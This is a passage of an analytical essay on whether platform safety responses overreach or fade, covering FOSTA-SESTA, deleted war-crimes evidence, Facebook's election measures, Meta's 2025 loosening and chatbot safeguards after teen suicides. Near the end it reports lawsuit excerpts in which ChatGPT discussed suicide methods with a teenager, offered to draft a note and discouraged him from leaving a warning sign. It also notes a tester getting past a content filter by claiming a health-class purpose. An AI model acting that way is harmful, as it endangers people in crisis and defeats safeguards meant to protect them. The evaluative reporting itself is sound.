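Meanwhile, investigators had lost a source of information. According to a 2019 FBI document, the agency's ability to find trafficking victims and perpetrators fell significantly after Backpage closed. Backpage had usually answered legal requests for information, but many of its replacements operated from abroad and might not. GAO said the effects of the law and the seizure were impossible to separate because they came five days apart, though the loss of Backpage's records did result from the seizure.

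Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, examined the closures of Backpage and Craigslist's personals section together. They measured how many sex advertisements per resident each of 153 American cities had on the two sites before the closures. They then tested whether crime figures changed more in cities that had relied more heavily on the sites, and found no effect on recorded trafficking cases, prostitution arrests, rapes or killings of women. The total number of advertisements returned almost to its earlier level within six months, and sites outside American jurisdiction accounted for about three-quarters of the growth at other sites.

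This is good evidence that the closures did not shrink the market for long. It is weaker evidence about trafficking, because most trafficking probably never appears in the records the researchers used. It also cannot rule out harm to sex workers, because the crime figures covered everyone. For example, if sex workers were the victims in a hypothetical 5% of a city's reported rapes, and those rapes rose by a third, the city's total would rise by less than 2%.

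Sex workers described serious losses. *Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020) describes an online survey in which 98 people compared their lives before and after April 2018. About 73% said they faced more economic instability, and 81% had trouble advertising. Some had lost websites where they could check whether a client had a history of violence. *The illegal market for sex in the United States* (Shah, 2026) reports from the same research that about a third experienced more violence from clients.

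Sex workers' rights activists ran the survey and recruited through their own networks, so the percentages may not apply to sex workers in general. The survey also had no comparison group. A second group of 38 people who worked on the street did not feel the same immediate effects. Blunt and Wolf went too far in concluding that their research suggests the law increased trafficking, because they did not measure trafficking. But the losses they describe are what one would expect when people lose the sites where they find and check clients.

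The main evidence in the law's favour comes from *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, an unpublished draft by Zeng, Chen and colleagues. After the law passed, prices for the youngest people listed on a site where clients review sex workers rose by 7% to 17% relative to prices for others. The researchers think prices rose because fewer minors were for sale. However, the site listed nobody as under 18, so they had to use clients' estimates of age to guess who might be a minor. Prices could also have risen because sellers wanted more money for the greater legal risk.

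On this evidence, FOSTA-SESTA was probably an overreaction. Its benefits are uncertain, most of the people it harmed were not traffickers, and prosecutors already had laws they could use to close Backpage.

### Lost evidence of war crimes

A video of a militant boasting of killing a prisoner breaks most platforms' rules, but it is also evidence of a crime. The International Criminal Court's case against the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli depended on footage from Facebook, according to BuzzFeed. Witnesses' videos can be just as valuable when investigators cannot reach the site of an attack.

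Platforms began removing evidence of atrocities in large quantities in response to Islamic State propaganda. YouTube introduced software to detect the propaganda in August 2017, and by that November The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* was reporting human rights groups' complaints about the removals. The problem therefore began before the Christchurch attack, but Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020) says governments pressed companies particularly hard for fast removals after it.

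Human Rights Watch found that 619 (11%) of the 5,396 posts and videos it had cited in its reports since 2007 had disappeared. The Syrian Archive, which collects evidence of atrocities in Syria, estimated that 21% of the nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos it had catalogued were no longer available. Platforms may not have removed all of these, since people also delete their own posts. But both counts leave out material that disappeared before the groups found it. About half of the videos YouTube removed in early 2020 came down before anyone had watched them.

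Facebook's own figures give some idea of how often it removed content by mistake. In the first three months of 2020 it removed 6.3 million items as terrorist propaganda and restored about 222,000, equivalent to 3.5%. It restored only 22,900 of these after an appeal. The true number of mistakes must be higher, because a witness in a war zone may be dead or otherwise unable to appeal.

Human Rights Watch accepts that companies should quickly take down posts that could incite violence, but it criticizes them for not preserving the material where international investigators could get it. National police can usually compel a company to hand over a removed video. International investigators lack that power, and they may start work years after the crime. It is unclear how long companies keep what they remove. YouTube restored at least one item after two years, so some of the evidence may still exist.

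Platforms could have hidden videos of war crimes from the public without destroying the evidence. American law already requires platforms that find child abuse images to take them down, keep them for 90 days and send a copy to a national centre, which may store it indefinitely. A similar archive for war crimes would protect the public from the videos just as well as deletion does. It would need money and careful design, with strict limits on access because the footage could expose witnesses to revenge. Campaigners were still asking platforms to preserve evidence when the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021 (Human Rights Watch, *Human Rights Groups Call on Social Media Platforms to Preserve Evidence*, 2021).

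### News photographs of Christchurch

The 4.5 million items Facebook removed in the six months after the Christchurch attack included some that did not break its normal rules. In Scoop's *Facebook reports removing millions of Christchurch mosque shooting posts*, Facebook executive Guy Rosen gave the example of news organisations that published still images from the attack. He said Facebook had removed everything out of respect for the victims.

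Three years after the outcry over the napalm photograph, Facebook removed journalism about a massacre knowingly, not because of a software error. Andrew Cushen of InternetNZ, which manages New Zealand's internet addresses, called such decisions "pretty extreme", though he also thought the figures showed that Facebook had learned from the attack.

Facebook did not say how many of the 4.5 million items were news images, so nobody can estimate the harm to readers. The benefit of removing them is also uncertain. A still image of an attack can distress survivors and please the attacker's admirers, and a ban without exceptions is easier to enforce in an emergency, when reviewers have no time to judge each publisher's purpose. That argument was strong in the first days, when people were uploading copies of the video every second, but much weaker by September, when Facebook could have put news images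 behind a warning screen, as it did with other violent pictures. The removals were therefore reasonable at first but probably went on too long.

### Years of neglect

A response that looks excessive for one incident may be small compared with all the harm that came before it. Critics of overreaction tend to leave out the harm from before the company acted. Companies often have good financial reasons to ignore a harm until someone forces them to deal with it. Backpage made money from the advertisements that the Senate condemned. Facebook received warnings about Myanmar for more than four years before it hired many reviewers.

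The harm from doing nothing is also harder to count. Human Rights Watch could list 619 missing items because it once had links to them, but nobody can identify the people in Myanmar whom Facebook might have protected by hiring more Burmese speakers in 2013.

Kuran and Sunstein accept much of this. They write that campaigns of the kind they describe often do good by "overcoming public torpor" about long-neglected problems. People who ignore probability may also treat a real risk as zero. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein argues that a vivid case can correct this neglect, because people protect themselves more readily when they can remember something going wrong.

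A sound precaution can look like an overreaction afterwards. Suppose a measure costs $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of preventing harm worth $20 million. On average it prevents $2 million of harm, so it is worth buying, but nine times out of ten it will prevent nothing and critics will call it a waste. It is fairer to judge a decision by what people could have known when they made it.

This is a strong defence of acting early on uncertain evidence, and it would have justified a large increase in Facebook's Burmese-speaking staff years before the crackdown. It is a weaker defence of FOSTA-SESTA. Craigslist removed its "adult" section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, and the trade moved to Backpage, so Congress could have expected it to move again in 2018. Opponents had also warned that closing the sites would put sex workers in more danger.

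Years of neglect are a reason to do something, but they don't show that a particular measure will work. In *Precautions against What?*, Sunstein (2005) argues that every precaution creates risks of its own, so nobody can simply choose to be cautious. Instagram faced this problem when it restricted posts about self-harm, because some teenagers relied on those posts for support.

### Warning signs in a rule

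Vague liability is the clearest sign that a response may do more harm than good. A company that faces prison sentences or lawsuits for leaving something up, but no penalty for taking down something lawful, will remove whatever might cause trouble. Craigslist closed its whole personals section, including any ordinary dating ads. Blunt and Wolf say that lists of violent clients might count as assisting prostitution under FOSTA-SESTA, and many of the sex workers they surveyed no longer knew what they could safely post. In 2021 a federal court in Texas held that the law was not unconstitutionally vague, but a law that is clear enough for a court can still frighten a cautious company into removing lawful posts. Australia's 2019 law on violent material was drafted hastily, but it at least defined the recordings it covered narrowly.

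The worse responses also tend to have no deadline for deciding whether to keep them. An emergency measure such as Facebook's ban on news images could expire after a month unless the company renewed it. Kuran and Sunstein suggest further safeguards, including cost-benefit analysis, scientific review and more protection for officials from public pressure. But that protection would also make it easier for officials to resist pressure when the public's alarm is justified.

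A review is of little use unless someone has collected the right data. Congress asked GAO to report on FOSTA-SESTA, but only on the damages and compensation victims had received, not on whether trafficking had fallen or sex workers were less safe. In December 2019 several senators proposed a study of the law's effects on sex workers' health and safety, and they had to propose it again in March 2022. By August 2026, more than eight years after the law passed, Shah still found its effect on trafficking difficult to estimate because little is known about how many people traffickers sell online.

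## Do the changes last?

Many of the changes don't last. Facebook began switching off the emergency settings it had used for the 2020 US election about a month after the vote. Twitter restored banned accounts within weeks of changing owners in 2022, and Meta relaxed its moderation in January 2025. The changes that have lasted are mostly cheap to run, shared between companies or required by law.

Ending a safety measure is sometimes right. Some measures removed a lot of lawful speech, and an emergency setting should end when the emergency does. But a company usually decides to end a measure after its critics have stopped paying attention, and it can often do so without telling anyone.

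### Facebook's election settings

Before the November 2020 election, Facebook's civic integrity team, which worked on elections and political misinformation, prepared 63 temporary "break the glass" measures. Some slowed the growth of political groups, and others let Facebook's software act on weaker evidence than usual. For example, if a classifier gave a post a 5% chance of inciting violence, Facebook reduced the post's distribution by 5%.

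*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) says that internal messages suggested this method was highly effective. It also affected many innocent posts. If the scores were accurate, 19 out of 20 posts rated 5% likely to break a rule didn't break one, though each lost only a little of its audience.

The fullest account of what happened next is a leaked staff draft that Jackson helped write for the January 6th Select Committee (2023), the House committee that investigated the Capitol riot. By early December, Facebook's metrics for violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels, and the company set a target date of 8 December for ending the emergency settings. It rolled back at least 34 of the 63 settings. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Facebook to keep its protections until Georgia's runoff on 5 January, but managers decided that a state election did not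 qualify for them.

Staff mistakenly switched off three of the measures too early. The company left them off because the change was "not likely to be obvious" and restoring them wasn't worth the risk. On 6 January, as rioters broke into the Capitol, employees began switching many of the measures back on.

| Measure | Switched off | Restored | Ended for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demoting posts in proportion to the chance that they incited violence or hatred | 3 December | After the riot began | 25 January |
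| Freezing comments in groups with a lot of hate speech and incitement | 1 December | After the riot began | 29 January |
| Demoting untrustworthy news outlets and promoting reliable ones | 10 December | 13 January | 16 February |
| Leaving political groups out of group recommendations | Never | – | – |
| Leaving groups less than 21 days old out of recommendations | Never | – | – |

Facebook ended the measures because violent incitement had fallen. But it had fallen while the measures were running, so Facebook could not conclude from the fall that they were no longer needed. Facebook weakened several of them in steps, which gave it some chance to notice a rebound, but the steps took only about ten days.

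Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, replied that Facebook had turned some measures off "responsibly and gradually" and had left many in place until the inauguration. He called it absurd to blame the riot on this one part of its election work. He also said Facebook had expected a disputed result and planned for it, which makes a target date six weeks before the inauguration hard to understand.

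Rosen's argument is better supported when it comes to the riot itself. Just after the election, while the measures were in force, the first "Stop the Steal" group gained more than 360,000 members in less than a day. By the end of November there had been 321 such groups, and Facebook had acted against 43. It had no rule against false claims that the election was stolen, so reviewers could act only when a group broke another rule. The measures had not stopped the movement in November, though keeping them on might have slowed it in December.

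Some of the measures probably reduced misinformation. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used Meta's data on views of news links and found that the share going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower from election day to 8 March 2021 than in the months on either side. That period includes the five weeks when Facebook had stopped demoting such outlets, so the average doesn't show whether those outlets regained their audience in December. The study also had no comparison group.

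Frances Haugen, who had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, said the company ended the measures "to prioritize growth over safety" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). Some of the measures did slow growth. But congressional investigators writing in Just Security found that proposals for bold measures at Facebook and Twitter met more resistance for political reasons than for openly financial ones. Facebook's managers had long worried that strict enforcement would fall mostly on right-wing pages and anger Republicans.

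The company publicly defended itself by saying the measures were too blunt for everyday use. One of them limited "deep reshares", posts that reach people through a chain of shares from someone they don't know. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist had estimated that such limits would cut political misinformation in links by 25% and halve it in photographs, according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021). A spokesman objected that the limit reduced harmless posts just as much. That is true, but the burden was modest because people could still post whatever they liked and share it with their friends.

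### A new owner at Twitter

Twitter's reversal came from a new owner who disagreed with the old rules. After buying the company in 2022, Elon Musk polled users on whether to restore the account of Donald Trump, whom Twitter had banned after the Capitol riot. About 15 million people voted, and a narrow majority said yes (Fortune, 2022). Musk then held a second poll on a "general amnesty" for suspended accounts, except those that had broken the law or sent egregious spam. About 72% voted yes, and on 24 November he announced that the amnesty would begin the following week.

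A week after Musk announced the amnesty, the campaign group Media Matters found that Twitter had already restored various accounts that spread misinformation or white nationalist ideas (Seavey, *Under Elon Musk’s new “general amnesty” plan, right-wing accounts pushing misinformation*, 2022). Online safety experts predicted more harassment and hate speech (Associated Press, *Musk says granting 'amnesty' to suspended Twitter accounts*, 2022). The studies of bans on Reddit and of banned influencers make that prediction plausible, but they measured the effects of removing people, and letting them back may not have exactly the opposite effects.

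There was a reasonable case for reviewing old suspensions, since some were probably mistakes or too long. But a poll can't show which ones. Voters saw no evidence about any account, and anyone with a Twitter login could vote.

Meta restored Trump's Facebook and Instagram accounts two months later, at the end of a two-year suspension (Fresh Air). Meta had set the length of the penalty in advance, which gave its decision a basis that Musk's lacked.

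### Meta's loosening of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and began replacing it with notes written by users. It also narrowed its rules on hateful speech. It planned to rely more on users' reports, instead of software searches, to find less serious violations. Software would still look for illegal and high-severity material, and teenagers would keep extra protection.

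Meta justified the change by saying it had been removing too much content. In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company said that it had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. That would be at least 200,000 mistaken removals a day. These are Meta's own estimates, published while it was defending a new policy, but a problem of that size would justify large changes.

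The company's main measure of harm is prevalence, the share of content views that are views of rule-breaking content. For violent and graphic content on Facebook, it has roughly tripled:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
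| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new training for the reviewers who label samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

In the middle of 2026, about 20 of every 10,000 views on Facebook were of violent content that broke the rules, up from 6–7 before the changes. On Instagram, the figure rose from 9–10 per 10,000 views at the end of 2025 to 14–15 in the second quarter of 2026.

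Part of the rise comes from how Meta estimates prevalence. Reviewers label a sample of views, so better-trained reviewers can find more violations even if what users see has not changed. The same thing happened in 2024, before the loosening (Meta, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024*). Meta also planned to start using AI to help measure prevalence in its reports on 2026, which makes the latest figures harder to compare with earlier ones.

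But Meta has admitted that the policy contributed. It said in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that violent content had increased on Facebook "as a result of changes we made to reduce mistakes," and that it had since taken steps to limit the increase. A company has little reason to blame its own policy for this unless it is true.

The prevalence of bullying on Facebook changed less. It had fallen from 0.14–0.15% in the third quarter of 2021 to 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024. It rose to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. It rose again in the third quarter, which Meta attributed largely to reviewer training. The company has reported no notable change since. The figure covers only bullying that a reviewer can recognise without knowing the people involved, so it misses much of what happens between classmates.

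A more basic weakness of prevalence is that it depends on what the rules prohibit. SMEX, a digital rights group, pointed out that when a company permits more, fewer posts count as violations, so measured harm can stay level while users see more abuse. Removal counts have the same problem. Facebook removed 3.4 million items as hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. It had removed 13.5 million in the second quarter of 2022. Some of the drop comes from the new rules and some from Meta searching less for violations, but Meta's figures don't separate the two.

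### Did Meta make fewer mistakes?

Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and had cut them by more than 75% by the summer. But a company can make fewer mistakes just by removing fewer posts. Suppose a company used to remove 100 posts a day, 15 of them wrongly, and now removes 42, four of them wrongly. It has cut its mistakes by nearly three-quarters, but it also removes 47 fewer posts a day that break its old rules.

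A better measure is precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave global precision figures for the first time, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). If one or two removals in ten were wrong before the changes, precision was between 80% and 90%. So Meta's removals probably became more accurate, but by much less than the 75% figure suggests.

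Outside groups have tried to measure abuse directly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta eased its moderation. Abusive comments rose from about 24,000 to 78,000, and violent threats from 1,800 to about 7,600, according to KSL's *Violent threats against lawmakers surged after Meta eased content moderation, report finds*. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, found that antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress rose nearly fivefold in early 2025 (The Jerusalem Post). Meta denies that its changes increased antisemitic content.

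These increases are too large to dismiss, but it's unclear how much the policy change contributed to them. The change came two weeks before Trump returned to office, and angry comments about Congress might have multiplied even under the old rules. Neither comparison included a platform that had kept its rules. Members of Congress also attract far more abuse than most people, so a fourfold rise in threats against them doesn't mean a fourfold rise for ordinary users.

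On this evidence, the loosening corrected some over-removal but also let through more violent content and probably more abuse. Meta could have pursued most of the reduction in mistaken removals without narrowing its rules, because two of the steps it credits, auditing its automated systems and adding a second review before removal, reduce mistakes under any rules.

### Staff and data

A company can also keep a rule but lose the people who enforce it. On 2 December 2020 Facebook announced it would split up its civic integrity team, which had designed the emergency settings. Facebook said this would spread the team's expertise through the company, but Haugen thought it weakened the work at a critical moment. Twitter also moved staff off election work after the vote. On election day, when more of those staff were available, tweets that Twitter labelled as misleading got about 70% of their views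 after the label went up, a higher share than in the surrounding two weeks.

Under Musk, Twitter laid off most of the team that reviewed tweets for abuse and false information (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The layoffs may partly explain why the company, by then called X, took 17 days to answer a report of massacre videos.

Platforms can cut reviewers without weakening enforcement if software does the job better. Meta planned to hand more of its human review to language models by the end of 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026). The company credits such models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of the year. Nudity is relatively easy to recognise, though, so the result may not carry over to threats or bullying.

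Outsiders have become less able to check claims like these. Bagchi and colleagues noted that X, like Reddit, had restricted access to its data and that the Facebook dataset they used had not been updated since 2022. Goldstein and colleagues studied removals around the Capitol riot using Meta's CrowdTangle, which the company closed in 2024. Meta says it is expanding access to a replacement, the Meta Content Library. Jackson objects that the company still decides who may study it and when.

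Even researchers with access can be misled if a platform changes its settings without telling them. In late 2020, academics working with Meta ran a randomised experiment comparing Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one, and found that the usual feed showed 40.9% less untrustworthy content. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency settings, which the published study did not report, may explain a considerable part of that gap. The academics who ran the experiment stand by their results.

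### What has endured

The industry body GIFCT's database of hashes (digital fingerprints of content) was still in use in October 2026, although no law required companies to create it. It costs very little to run, and a member that left would lose the hashes other companies contribute. The system also removes little that people want to defend, apart from news footage and evidence of crimes.

Meta kept working against child abuse images while it loosened other policies. Its services sent 1.7 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the American national centre in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.6 million in the fourth. In the first half of 2026 Meta acted on 33.2 million items worldwide, more than 97% of which it found before anyone reported them, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). More reports could mean more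 abuse rather than better detection, but they show that the company kept looking. Hash matching is cheap to run, companies share the lists, American law requires reporting, and no political party wants the material left up. Because these advantages all occur together, this case can't show which matters most.

Instagram's ban on graphic self-harm images has lasted since 2019 without a shared database. For most of that time no law required it either, although Britain's Online Safety Act now requires much of the same protection for children. The ban has probably lasted because it is narrow and allows most of the milder posts that its critics wanted to protect.

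Facebook made one of its emergency settings, a demotion of likely hate speech, permanent in December 2020, but only after raising the required confidence from 50% to 70%, which spared more innocent posts. According to Jackson, it dropped other changes to groups after an internal study found that they reduced growth a lot relative to the harm they prevented. By contrast, a broad rule can become a political liability. Facebook restricted QAnon in August 2020, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would remove QAnon content only when it also found signs of a threat.

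Legal duties are harder to drop, because a new owner or chief executive cannot repeal them. EU regulators spent the first half of 2026 testing large platforms' assessments of the risks they pose, including to children, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026). In August 2026 Meta agreed with a bipartisan group of American state attorneys general on protections for teenagers, and published *An Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube to Join Us in Supporting Teens*. A company that has to bear the cost of a protection has a reason to want its rivals to bear it too.

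The law can also lead a company to do less than it did voluntarily. Meta used to publish its enforcement figures every quarter, but since 2026 it has published them twice a year to match the timetable in the EU's Digital Services Act.

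## What have AI companies changed after users died?

After parents sued over a child's death, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat, and OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT for teenagers and people in crisis. In OpenAI's own tests, its newer models respond more safely to people who talk about suicide. Outside testers also found some improvement, but alerts to parents could arrive a day or more late. Nobody has shown that these changes reduce harm to users.

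A chatbot company's own software writes the replies its users see, whereas Instagram chose which of other people's posts to show Molly Russell. With a chatbot, there is no post to take down, and no other user can report the conversation because it is private. The company therefore has to make its model respond well in the first place, or keep some people from using it.

### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters and imitations of famous ones. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, spent months talking to an imitation of Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in *Game of Thrones*, and became deeply attached to it. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that they had knowingly built a product that made children dependent on it and that it caused her son's death. The defendants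 contested the suit.

Character.AI announced its first safeguards on the day Garcia sued, nearly eight months after Setzer died. A pop-up would show a crisis line number when someone typed certain phrases about self-harm. Users would also get a notice after an hour of chatting and a clearer reminder that the characters were not real, and the company adjusted its models to give minors less suggestive material. A pop-up that only reacts to wording it recognises could easily miss messages like Setzer's last ones, in which, according to Garcia's complaint, he wrote of "coming home" to the character.

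In December 2024, after families in Texas also sued, Character.AI announced a separate, more restrained model for under-18s. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, and declined to rule at that early stage that a chatbot's output counts as speech. On 29 October 2025 Character.AI said it would remove open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit. They could still use the characters to make stories and videos.

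The ban is the most drastic change that either company has made. It probably works better than the earlier ones, because the 2026 audit of social media safety features found that removing a risky feature protects children better than surrounding it with warnings. But the ban works only if the company can tell who is under 18, and a teenager who loses one chatbot can find another. Character.AI has not shown how many minors stopped talking to chatbots altogether. The ban also put little of the company's business at risk, since it said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users.

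In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so a jury is unlikely to decide whether the product caused Setzer's death.

### The Raine family's suit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, at first for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August.

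Most of what the public knows about his conversations comes from excerpts that the family's lawyers chose for their *First Amended Complaint*. In these excerpts, ChatGPT discussed methods with him in detail and offered to draft a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. OpenAI did not end the conversations. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the lawyers also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide and that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

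OpenAI replied in court on 25 November that ChatGPT had not caused the death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it and that people around him had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI had blamed Adam for breaking its terms of use.

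Both sides' numbers could be right. The family's lawyers say Adam was having about 300 exchanges a day with ChatGPT by April, so 100 referrals over several months would have been a tiny share of its replies. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove what caused his death, but they do not clear OpenAI, because a product can endanger someone who is already at risk.

OpenAI argued in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's excerpts were selective, and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. In December the family chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, leaving the court to decide what the public may read.

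### Did OpenAI loosen its rules first?

In October 2025 the family's lawyers added a more serious accusation, that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm twice before Adam died, to keep people talking. If they can prove this, the damages could be higher. OpenAI publishes these rules, so outsiders can partly check the claim.

OpenAI made the first change in May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used. Under its July 2022 guidelines, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse to discuss self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that." Under the new ones, it was not supposed to "change or quit the conversation", but it also must not encourage or enable self-harm. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) quotes both versions, so the change in wording is not in doubt.

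The motive for the change and its date are both disputed. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to respond to such messages with sympathy while withholding instructions. If so, it had stopped relying on flat refusals more than a year before GPT-4o's release. Edelson says the company changed the rule to "prioritize engagement". It might also have done so because it thought a flat refusal was a bad way to treat suicidal people.

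The second accusation, about February 2025, is weaker. In a press summary, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the lawyers say OpenAI "downgraded" its ban on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to take care in risky situations. That is misleading. OpenAI did leave self-harm off a new list of "disallowed content", but its *Model Spec* (2025), the rulebook published on the day of the alleged downgrade, still said that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm" and used a request for suicide methods as an example of something to refuse. The lawyers call staying engaged the "primary directive", but this version ranked it below the ban, since users and outside developers could override the instruction to stay in the conversation but not the ban.

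The lawyers also point to a rise in the share of Adam's chats that contained self-harm language, from 1.6% in January to 17% in April. A boy whose crisis was getting worse would probably have written more about it under any rules, so the timing is poor evidence that the February change caused the rise.

The written rules in force when Adam died therefore prohibited much of what the complaint quotes. As with Facebook in Myanmar, the failure seems to have been in enforcement. Enforcing a chatbot's rules mostly means training the model to follow them, and OpenAI has admitted that this training was unreliable.

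### Long conversations

OpenAI made that admission on the day the family sued. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it said it trains the model to withhold instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the person's feelings and give the number of a crisis line. A classifier checks the model's replies and blocks those that break the rules. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. Staff review conversations in which someone seems to be planning to hurt others, but OpenAI said that, for privacy reasons, it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police.

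These layers work best in short exchanges. ChatGPT may correctly give a crisis number when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the rules. OpenAI said that parts of the safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. It did not explain why. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so weeks of intimate, agreeable talk can probably outweigh its training. OpenAI also said its classifier had missed some replies because it underestimated how serious they were.

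This combination of weaknesses is bad because many of the people most at risk probably talk to a chatbot for hours every day. A company that tests its model only with single questions would also miss the problem.

### What OpenAI added

| Date | Change | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | Sends conversations that show acute distress to a different model | Software noticing the distress |
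| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls and alerts | The teenager agreeing to link accounts |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for how ChatGPT should treat under-18s | Knowing who is under 18 |
| 20 January 2026 | Age prediction | Guesses from behaviour |
| 7 May 2026 | Trusted contacts for adults | The user naming someone in advance |
| 14 May 2026 | Notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next | Software noticing the earlier signs |
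| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Age prediction, or the age a user gives |

The first change switches people to a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, when software detects that they are in distress. OpenAI had found that these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). But a person whose distress the software misses stays with the ordinary model.

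In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT could miss signs of risk when someone mentioned suicide in one chat and then asked an innocent-looking question in a new one. In May 2026, it introduced safety summaries to address this. A separate model writes a short factual note about the first chat, which ChatGPT can consult in the second. OpenAI says it keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious risks. In its own evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes about people in crisis.

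### Parental controls

According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent can use the controls only after the teenager accepts an invitation to link their accounts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off voice mode, image generation or memory of earlier chats. The teenager's account also gets stricter filters on graphic, sexual and romantic material. The teenager can unlink the account at any time, though the parent is notified. OpenAI acknowledges that someone who tries can get around the filters.

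The alerts are the feature most relevant to suicide. If the software detects that a linked teenager may be thinking of self-harm, trained staff review the case. If they see signs of acute distress, they contact the parents by email, text message and phone notification.

Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for families, called OpenAI's parental controls "a good starting point" when they launched. In November 2025, it tested them with messages that explicitly mentioned suicide. According to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, some warnings never came, and the others took from 24 to more than 48 hours, which is too late to be useful in an emergency. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, a report for the Family Online Safety Institute, also found delays in tests with a simulated teenager's account.

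Later tests had conflicting results. Nelson (2026), in *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, triggered no alerts despite repeated attempts, but in a June 2026 test by AirDroid, an alert reached the parent within two minutes. AirDroid sells its own parental-control software and has little reason to overstate how well OpenAI's works, so its result is fairly credible, though the test was small. Two minutes leaves hardly any time for staff to review a conversation, so either OpenAI's reviewers had become very fast or the company no longer waited for them in every case. Sending some alerts without waiting for review would speed up real warnings but also let more false alarms through.

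AirDroid got past one of ChatGPT's content filters by adding a line to a request about extreme beauty ideals, saying it was for a health class presentation. ChatGPT then answered in full. This kind of filter is hard to fix because some teenagers really are preparing health class presentations.

Even perfect parental controls would protect only the teenagers whose families use them. Common Sense Media, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, says experience with social media shows that most families do not benefit from such controls because they do not understand them or never turn them on. OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" in February 2026 but gave no figures.

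### Guessing who is under 18

OpenAI uses age prediction to decide which ChatGPT accounts get teenage settings. According to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age they gave, how old the account is, what time of day they are active and how they use ChatGPT. If the estimate is uncertain, the account gets the teenage settings. An adult wrongly given these settings can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

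OpenAI did not publish an error rate. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in March 2026 that the system misclassified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million of them would get adult settings.

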